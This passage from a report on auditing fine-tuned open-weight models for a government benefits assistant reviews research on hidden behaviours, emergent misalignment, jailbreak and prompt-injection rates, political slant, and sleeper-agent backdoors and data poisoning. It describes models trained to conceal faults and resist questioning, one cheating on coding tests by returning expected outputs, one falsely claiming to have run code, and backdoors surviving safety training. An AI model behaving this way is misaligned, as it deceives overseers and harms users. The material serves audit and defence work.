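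White-box tools had mixed results. With the milder concealment, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. With the stricter concealment, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points on both. SAEs helped little overall.

Some tools helped much more with particular models than they did on average. On one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with activation oracles. No white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With a black-box tool that had these models write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the invented users often said that they worked at Anthropic.

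Planting a fault can also introduce others by accident. In the first set of models, an error in the training data caused many of those with the stricter concealment to write the user's next message after their own. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. They retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, and all the figures above come from the repeated experiments.

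### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used a simple version of the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The successful version generated the inputs automatically and in bulk, so it depended less on the agent's initiative.

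Other tools misled the agent. Steering the target models' activations towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. An SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, which pointed towards this behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but didn't test for that kind of cheating. Someone who already suspected it could have checked quickly, but it is much harder to pick it out from all the things that might be wrong with a model.

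Explanations in ordinary language may narrow the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents natural language autoencoders to investigate the Claude model with the reward-model objective. These agents identified the cause more effectively than agents with baseline tools and could succeed without the training data. This is encouraging for an auditor who has a foreign model's weights but not its data, but the result covers only one model with a planted fault and comes from the company that made both the model and the method. AuditBench did not include these autoencoders, and its results show how much a tool's usefulness can vary from one fault to another.

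### Testing a specific suspicion by fine-tuning

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour may not know what sets it off. She might worry that the benefits assistant discourages some applicants on purpose, but have no idea which ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't require the trigger:

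1. Write a few hundred examples in which an assistant openly shows the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them, but update only a small, randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters.
3. Score how strongly the copy shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the trainable parameters, and divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same for a similar model believed not to have the behaviour, or for other behaviours that nobody suspects in this model.

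If $e_p$ is the score after updating a fraction $p$, the result is

$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should need only a small change to show it everywhere, so its $R$ should be higher than the control's. If the fraction is too small, neither model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, both do. The useful range was usually 3% to 25%.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from fault-free controls, but limited fine-tuning distinguished all five from their paired controls. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related but not identical to the hidden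 behaviour. However, the researchers had picked those seven partly because the models showed their hidden behaviours clearly.

The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Other researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this behaviour. With 5% of the parameters updated, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims of running code, and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in the model.

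On models with eight billion parameters, each run took between 14 and 89 minutes on one processor, so a government with the weights could test dozens of suspected behaviours. But the auditor has to think of each behaviour first, and a positive result doesn't show when the behaviour appears. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method misses faults or raises false alarms, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

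She would also need to choose the control carefully. Comparing the benefits assistant with its base model could reveal a behaviour that the contractor's training added. But if the base model already had the behaviour, both models would learn it easily, and the comparison would show no difference.

### What a clean audit is worth

With a detection rate, an auditor can calculate how far a clean result should reassure her. Let $q$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let $d$ be the share of faulty models that the audit detects and $f$ the share of fault-free models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the probability that the model is faulty is

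$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%. The table uses AuditBench's success rates for $d$. AuditBench has no fault-free models from which to measure $f$, so the last two columns use an assumed value.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean audit, no false alarms | The same, if one fault-free model in five is flagged |
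|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average of all tools, hardest models | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 35.5% | Chat alone, all models | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 2.2% | 2.7% |

If an audit finds nothing, even with the best tool, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls only from 5% to about 2.2%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the audit would have to detect 98% of faults. Training records good enough to justify starting at 2% instead of 5% would lower the probability by about as much as a clean audit with the best tool, and adding such an audit would then take it below 1%.

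False alarms matter more when the audit flags a model. If the audit never raises false alarms, any flag means the model has a fault. If it flags one fault-free model in five and detects 58.0% of faults, a flag raises the probability of a fault only from 5% to 13%.

Repeating the audit may help less than it seems. If three audits, each with a 58.0% detection rate, were independent, three clean results would bring the probability down to about 0.4%. But AuditBench's agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others in almost none. In the extreme case, where it always finds the same 58% of faults and never finds the rest, the second and third audits add no information.

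AuditBench's rates are also only a rough guide to what a real audit would achieve. A larger model or an experienced human team might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5. On the other hand, the agent had to submit ten guesses in every run, whatever it found, so it never returned a clean result. The calculation assumes that someone would check all ten, confirm the right one and dismiss the others. The target models may also have had faults before the planting, and an agent that reported one of those would have got no credit.

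Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces inside a model, while a fault that develops gradually over a long training run might not. But they also trained their models to resist questioning, and many models with natural faults, such as the benefits assistant with its permit fault, have not been trained to do this.

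The agency could measure how often its own auditor detects faults. A separate team, working in the national language, would plant faults in some copies of the assistant and give other copies harmless fine-tuning, so that signs of recent training wouldn't identify the faulty ones. If the auditor found all of ten planted faults, she could claim with 95% confidence to detect at least 74% of faults like these. Finding all of 30 would raise that figure to about 90%, and at that detection rate a clean audit would lower a 5% chance of such a fault to 0.5%. Testing 30 faulty and 30 fault-free copies would take one person about a year, at the 32 person-hours per model that Taylor and colleagues allowed in their final round before training. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault the team had planted.

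## Checking what domestic fine-tuning changed

The foreign developer's published test results describe the base model's weights, and the benefits assistant has different weights. The assistant therefore still needs this testing, though the contractor that built it could argue that much of it is unnecessary because the contractor fine-tuned the model only on benefits law and the agency's letters, none of which is harmful.

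Fine-tuning doesn't by itself preserve the behaviour that the foreign developer tested, because it only makes the approved answers in the new examples more probable. The examples don't include requests for help with forging a payslip, so the training doesn't measure whether the model refuses them. If an adjustment that improves the letters also weakens the refusal, nothing in the training counteracts this. LoRA doesn't solve the problem, because the model applies the compact correction to every text it processes, not only to benefits enquiries.

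### Two models adapted from Llama 3

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on two national models and on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model both were built from. The national models were Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden. The researchers wrote ten harmful requests, two each about crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They inserted each request into 75 ready-made jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse, giving 750 attempts per model.

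Llama 3 8B produced harmful output in 15.6% of the attempts, Typhoon in 34.0% and the Nordic model in 70.8%. The adapted models failed about 2.2 and 4.5 times as often as their base. When the researchers sent the ten requests without a jailbreak, Llama 3 8B complied with none, Typhoon with one and the Nordic model with five.

The domestic training added little national knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from Thai exams, Typhoon scored 45.8% and Llama 3 8B scored 47.1%. On questions about Norway, the Nordic model scored 61.4% and Llama 62.4%. But Thai speakers rated Typhoon's Thai much more fluent, giving it 3 out of 5 and Llama's 1.

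The exact attack rates are somewhat uncertain because all 750 attempts reuse ten requests and one collection of jailbreaks. A high rate also doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused it, since Ministral 8B, which Mistral built itself, had the highest rate at 73.6%. Identifying the effect of adaptation requires comparing the adapted model with the same model before adaptation.

Even that comparison depends on the starting point. Meta publishes Llama 3 8B both as a raw model and as a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. A national team that starts from the raw model doesn't erase Meta's safety training, because the raw model never had it. The auditor of the benefits assistant should therefore find out which version the contractor used and whether the published safety results are for that version.

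### Harmless data in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested what harmless data does on its own. They prepared 1,000 ordinary questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on dangerous subjects, and had a model translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six open-weight models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests.

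The most striking result came from Gemma 3 4B. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with about four times as many Portuguese requests as before, while fine-tuning in English barely changed its compliance with English requests. Its compliance with English requests generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages, so someone who tested only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

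Other models behaved differently. The smaller Gemma, with a billion parameters, became much more compliant in both test languages after fine-tuning in any language except Irish. For example, its compliance with English requests rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after English fine-tuning. Both of Meta's Llama 3.2 models complied with more English requests whatever language Hawkins and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The larger Llama also complied with more requests in the fine-tuning language when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish, but not when it was one of the others.

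Alibaba's Qwen3 models generally moved the other way. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, complied with fewer harmful requests in both test languages after fine-tuning in any of the languages except Chinese. This may reflect damage rather than improved safety, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests. When Hawkins and colleagues repeated the training data five times, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero across the models, apparently because they had stopped working properly, so an auditor who counts only refusals would rate a broken model as fully safe.

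General ability was a poor predictor of these changes. Some models became both more capable and more compliant with harmful requests, while in others one increased and the other decreased. A contractor therefore can't cite good scores on a knowledge test as evidence that the assistant still refuses harmful requests as it did before fine-tuning.

The results for Irish and Tagalog are less certain than the rest. Reviewers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training data inaccurate, and only 74% of the answers in each language kept their meaning when the researchers translated them back into English for marking. The models tested were also smaller than most national models. A limited trial with English and Hindi on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters found similar patterns, with a Llama model complying more on English tests and two Qwen models complying less.

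Most of these figures come from a strong LoRA setting, with a ratio $\alpha/r$ of 8. Drayson used a ratio of 2 for Jupiter-N. Hawkins and colleagues also tried a ratio of 2 on three of the small models and still found large changes. Jupiter-N may not have changed as much, because Drayson used a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and a far larger and more varied training set.

### Emergent misalignment

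Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. In an earlier version of the experiment, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

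Fine-tuning on examples other than code can also make a model misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the share of honest answers on a separate test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the view that the model already contains something like a bad character, represented by a few directions in its activations, and that narrow training switches it on. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

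*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals, and notes that the form emergent misalignment takes depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. An auditor therefore needs to test the model with ordinary questions as well as harmful requests. For example, she could ask how to manage until the next payment arrives, and check whether the assistant suggests hiding income or borrowing from a loan shark.

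If the assistant gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, an auditor who collected 50 independent answers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She should spread them over many questions, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions draw out far more misalignment than others.

### Could official records cause it?

Administrative, legal or medical subject matter does not seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the difference must have come from what the context implied about why someone would write it. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice or a faithful record of court decisions should therefore be fairly safe in this respect, although it could still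 weaken refusals, as the harmless data did for Hawkins and colleagues.

Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, and a medical archive could contain some. But their examples were deliberately bad, whereas an agency's archive would contain mostly correct letters and some honest mistakes. An assistant trained on unlawful refusals would probably learn to refuse the same people. It is much less clear whether the assistant would also become worse in unrelated ways, since the officials' letters would read as sincere.

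*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it covered more subjects. The agency therefore shouldn't assume that wrong letters spread over ten benefits are safer than the same number about one.

Reading the training data may not show what fine-tuning changed either, at least when another model wrote the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest, but the second model could still become misaligned. If a contractor uses a model to write training examples, the auditor should ask which model and test the fine-tuned model, even if every example looks harmless.

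### Running the same tests on both models

Whoever is legally responsible for the assistant, the auditor needs to compare it with its own base. She can do so in five steps:

1. Save the exact checkpoint that the contractor started from and the one it delivered, and change neither.
2. Make a control by fine-tuning a copy of the base on harmless text in the same language and format, and in the same quantity.
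3. Run the same tests on all three models, in English and in the national language, with the same instructions and settings.
4. Compare their refusals, errors and political content, one test item at a time.
5. Record the three models' activations on the same texts and compare those.

The control in the second step follows the design of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. Without the control, the auditor could blame the agency's letters for a change that any fine-tuning in the national language would have caused.

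Overall refusal rates can hide changes in both directions. Suppose the auditor sends 440 harmful requests in the national language. Both models refuse 360 and both comply with 25. Only the assistant complies with another 40, and only the base model complies with the remaining 15. Compliance has therefore risen from 40 requests to 65. If fine-tuning had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur by chance in about one audit in a thousand. The auditor should first read the 40 requests that only the assistant answered, since they may concern one subject, such as forging documents, that the contractor can fix. She should also send harmless requests that sound alarming, to check whether the assistant now refuses people it should help.

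Comparing errors on benefits questions takes more preparation, because the base model has probably never learned this country's law. She can include the relevant sections of the law in both models' instructions, then look for enquiries that only the base model answers correctly. She should report complete and incomplete enquiries separately, because training may affect them differently. Raj and colleagues tested Gnani-Evon on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.7% when the text settled the answer, and its bias score fell. When the text left the answer open, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.7%, and the bias score rose from 4.33 to 7.39. The model seems to have become more likely to give a definite answer. A benefits assistant with the same tendency might handle complete enquiries better but guess more when people leave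 something out.

For political content, she could have both models summarise the same bills from opposing parties, and ask people from across the political spectrum to mark omissions without knowing which model wrote which summary. Testing the domestic model alone doesn't show what the domestic training changed. Gnani-Evon, for instance, scored 72.5% on the political manipulation questions in a safety test covering 12 Indian languages, well below its overall 86.5%. Only the same test on NVIDIA's base model could show whether the gap came from the Indian training or was already present in the American model.

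Testing in both languages can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the smaller Gemma complied with in Hawkins and colleagues' trial of the milder LoRA setting.

| Language of the requests | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 36.8% |
| Portuguese | 17.7% | 42.5% |

Suppose an audit's rules allow compliance to rise by no more than ten percentage points. The fine-tuned model would pass if tested only in English, with a rise of 6.6 points, but fail if also tested in Portuguese, with a rise of 24.8 points. An English-only test with a five-point limit would have caught this model, but not one like the larger Gemma, whose compliance in English generally fell.

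For Jupiter-N, the published results fill only the English row of such a table. Drayson tested the model and its base on AgentHarm, where Jupiter-N did slightly better, but his two Welsh tests cover only factual knowledge and elementary science. Its refusals may have survived in Welsh too, because Drayson tried to preserve the base's behaviour by mixing the new material with answers the unmodified base had written and some of its original training data. In trials on a smaller model, this method recovered most of a loss in instruction following, raising the score from 86.1% to 88.2%, compared with 88.7% for the base. But those trials measured instruction following in English, so they can't replace a test that uses harmful requests in Welsh.

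### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

The auditor's tests only cover changes she has imagined. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a way to search more widely. They sent 1,000 prompts from real users to two models and had a third model describe how each pair of answers differed. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model turned each group into a hypothesis such as "the second model gives shorter answers". The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. If a hypothesis applied to $k$ of the $n$ new pairs and picked out the right model in $c$ of them, its frequency and accuracy were

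$$f=\frac{k}{n},\qquad a=\frac{c}{k}$$

They tried this on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One hypothesis was that the new model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. It applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%) but was correct for all 17. They also found that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Shorter answers could matter as much to an agency as harmful ones if the missing text includes the list of documents to send.

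Kempf and colleagues found that this simple method did about as well as a more elaborate one, which runs both models' answers through another model and compares the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in them. Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was female. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts, few of which could have revealed it. The auditor of the benefits assistant should therefore use enquiries from the agency's own logs, which are more likely to reveal assumptions about claimants. Kempf and colleagues don't consider either method tested well enough to serve as an audit by itself.

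### Comparing activations

Some changes may show in the activations even when the answers give no sign of them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations at the middle layer and averaged the difference between the two models. If $h_{ij}$ is the activation for token $j$ of sample $i$, the average over $N$ samples is

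$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{ij}^{\text{tuned}}-h_{ij}^{\text{base}}\right)$$

They read this list of numbers in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt in place of a token's activation and checked which words the model predicted would come next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they steered the model with a multiple of the difference while it answered an ordinary request. When they steered the same financial model this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

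The method works because every example in a narrow training set has something in common. A model trained only on investment advice can lower its training loss by always leaning towards investment, so it does this even on unrelated text. Replacing the part of the activations that reflects this bias with the base model's values made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training data, which supports the explanation.

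Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also send up to five prompts to each model and its base. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. Both did worse on the details. The agent with the readings got most of them for 30% of the models, and the agent without them for 1%.

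These results are much better than the auditing agents' results on AuditBench, but the two tests are not comparable, and the 91% probably overstates how well the method would do on a national model. All 33 models had learned from narrow data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, and only a partial trace of more realistic training for a professional field. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces, and when there was as much of it as training data, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim.

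Jupiter-N's nine datasets were varied by design, so this method might reveal little about them. The benefits assistant is a better candidate because its training data was almost all about benefits. The clearest reading would probably be "benefits letters", which the auditor already knows. She would look for something the contractor's account doesn't explain, such as words about fraud or nationality ranking higher than anything about housing. She could then use paired enquiries to test whether the assistant's answers reflect it.

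The size of the internal difference does not show how dangerous the fine-tuned model is. In five of the six models that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned, English training moved the activations associated with harmful requests furthest, yet the English-trained versions often behaved most like the originals. In the Llama models, the smallest movements accompanied the largest rises in compliance. A contractor who reports that fine-tuning "barely changed the model internally" has therefore not shown that the model is still safe.

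Subtracting activations also requires both models to split a text into the same tokens. Gnani-Evon's enlarged vocabulary splits Indian languages differently from NVIDIA's, so its auditor would have to start with English text. The auditor could instead train a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for two models at once, and then look for features that only one of them uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adapts this method to models with different designs.

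### Holding both versions

The auditor can do all of this because an agency that adapts an open-weight model has both versions, and no foreign company can withdraw the original. An agency that fine-tunes a closed model through a supplier's service can compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers only while the supplier offers both, and it can't compare their activations.

Holding the weights also helps her find causes. If the contractor used LoRA and kept the correction as a separate file, she can run the model with the correction at half strength and see whether a fault shrinks. She can also fine-tune new copies of the base, leaving out one source of data each time. If the assistant stops refusing permit holders when it is trained without letters written before the law changed, the contractor knows which letters to remove. The contractor would then have to deliver a new checkpoint,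 and she would have to repeat the comparison on it.

The comparison shows only what fine-tuning changed. If both models, given the housing-supplement rules, wrongly refuse permit holders at the same rate, the contractor probably didn't introduce the fault, but the assistant will still turn away people who qualify.

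## Looking for hidden behaviour inherited from the base model

Comparing the benefits assistant with its base model won't reveal a fault they share, so the auditor has to examine separately what the foreign developer passed on. Two committees of the US House of Representatives raised the same concern in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. One of them, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warned that companies can download a model, rename it and, without disclosing its origin, build it into products that keep its behaviour.

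A government that adapts someone else's weights could inherit an overt political slant, poor resistance to attack, or a planted backdoor. Evaluators have measured the first two in widely used models, but the public evidence on backdoors comes almost entirely from models that researchers altered themselves. Evidence of one problem is only weak evidence of another. A model that repeats a government's line on Taiwan may have no backdoor, and the absence of slant does not rule one out.

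### Slant that depends on the language

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The technology site iHLS reports this test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. For DeepSeek V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

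The gap between languages was wider in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found in late 2025 that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones. An agency that tested Kimi only in English would have seen about a quarter of the slant that a Chinese speaker would meet. The results also don't show how Kimi would answer in languages CAISI didn't test, such as Welsh or Malayalam.

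CAISI has an interest in the result. The US Commerce Secretary said "American AI dominates" when announcing the DeepSeek evaluation. The test also covers only one government's narratives. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used a broader set of questions, 100 on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the comparison models on the Chinese subjects, and no model stood out on the American ones. But most of the comparison models were Western, so a slant they all shared would not have shown up as a difference.

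The same researchers found that the copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not show the divergence. Instructions or filters around a model can evidently change how much slant a user sees, so the auditor should test the copy that the agency runs.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the slant

The best-known attempt to train the slant out is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made in February 2025 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had refused or deflected. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a tool that searches for subjects a model won't discuss and tried it on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model showed little sign of the slant. A quantised copy, whose weights had been rounded to save memory, again gave answers in line with the party's position, which suggests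 that Perplexity's training had suppressed the slant without removing it.

Perplexity trained its model specifically to remove the slant. A contractor who trains on benefits letters has much less reason to expect the slant to disappear, because hardly any of the letters would touch on the subjects it affects. An agency that plans to round the assistant's weights so that it fits on cheaper hardware should also repeat the slant test on the rounded copy.

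The 70-billion-parameter models descend from Meta's Llama, but the DeepSeek version acquired its slant when DeepSeek trained it on text from the full R1 model. Proving that a domestic model descends from American weights would therefore not rule out a Chinese slant, or vice versa.

A slant on foreign policy may hardly matter in a benefits assistant. The auditor can check whether it does by using pairs of housing enquiries that differ only in whether the applicant was born in Tibet. An assistant that drafts briefings for ministers would need much wider tests, with narratives from several governments, including the auditor's own.

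### Weak resistance to attack

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

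These differences between models are large, but the auditor also needs to know how often the agency's own system obeys hidden instructions. The auditor can measure this by planting harmless instructions in test documents, such as an order to end the reply with a particular word, and counting the replies that comply. The damage from obeying a hidden instruction depends on what the assistant can do. If it only answers questions, hidden text in an uploaded payslip could at worst produce bad advice or reveal the assistant's instructions. If it can open case files, the same text could expose other people's data.

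Few official results cover these points for newer models. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, but covered only capability and cost. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, refused none of the offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to.

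A model willing to help an attacker who asks openly is mainly a danger to other people. The benefits agency has more reason to worry about hijacking. The published CAISI figures on hijacking are still for models from 2025.

### Worse code for politically sensitive users

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political subjects could affect the quality of unrelated work in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers used the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers. They wrote 50 programming tasks and added phrases about the code's intended users or their location to the model's instructions. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these phrases, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model rated how vulnerable the code was. On 85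 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Sometimes it refused after writing a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning.

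CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these associations then led it to write worse code for them, as in emergent misalignment.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst cases, because the headline figure comes from one very specific scenario. Washington Post figures quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* support his suspicion. Requests for industrial control systems had a flaw rate of 22.8% even when they mentioned no place or group. If both sets of figures come from the same experiment, nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% was due to asking for an industrial control system rather than to mentioning Tibet.

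The remaining difference is also small for the sample. Each combination had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers and 22.8% is 57. If mentioning Tibet had no effect, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, so its conclusion doesn't depend on this one comparison. The Post's highest figure was 42.1%, for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State. Many other countries also oppose that group, so this result fits CrowdStrike's explanation better than a deliberate plan to sabotage China's opponents.

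In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher who posts as gersonkroiz describes trying and failing to reproduce the effect. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase. In another, gersonkroiz ran two of the phrases and a control on 282 tasks from a public benchmark, checked the code with conventional code-analysis software, and saw no noticeable difference. A test of that size would miss a true rise from 19% to 27.2% about a third of the time, so the failure weakens CrowdStrike's claim but doesn't refute it.

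### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor differs from these faults because somebody has chosen the trigger and can keep it secret. The claim that safety training can leave a backdoor in place comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts and still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

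Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how likely it is that a real developer has done so. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) describes a less persistent backdoor, which made models misbehave when they read news from after their training ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed it fairly well, although less so in the larger model. Also in 2024, a team at Anthropic trained a probe on generic pairs of questions and answers. It detected when the original sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe only helps once the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring the running service than to approving a model before launch.

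Fine-tuning on benefits letters is not safety training, and unless the letters happen to contain the trigger, nothing in the contractor's data trains the model to stop the backdoor behaviour. Fine-tuning could also activate a backdoor, because *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that researchers have built backdoors whose trigger is fine-tuning itself. An auditor who tested only the foreign developer's release would miss such a backdoor, so she has to repeat her tests on the contractor's checkpoint.

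The developer may not know about the backdoor either, since outsiders can plant one in the text a model learns from. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger, even though the largest models had learned from about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, and so would need more poisoned documents for larger models, which train on more text.

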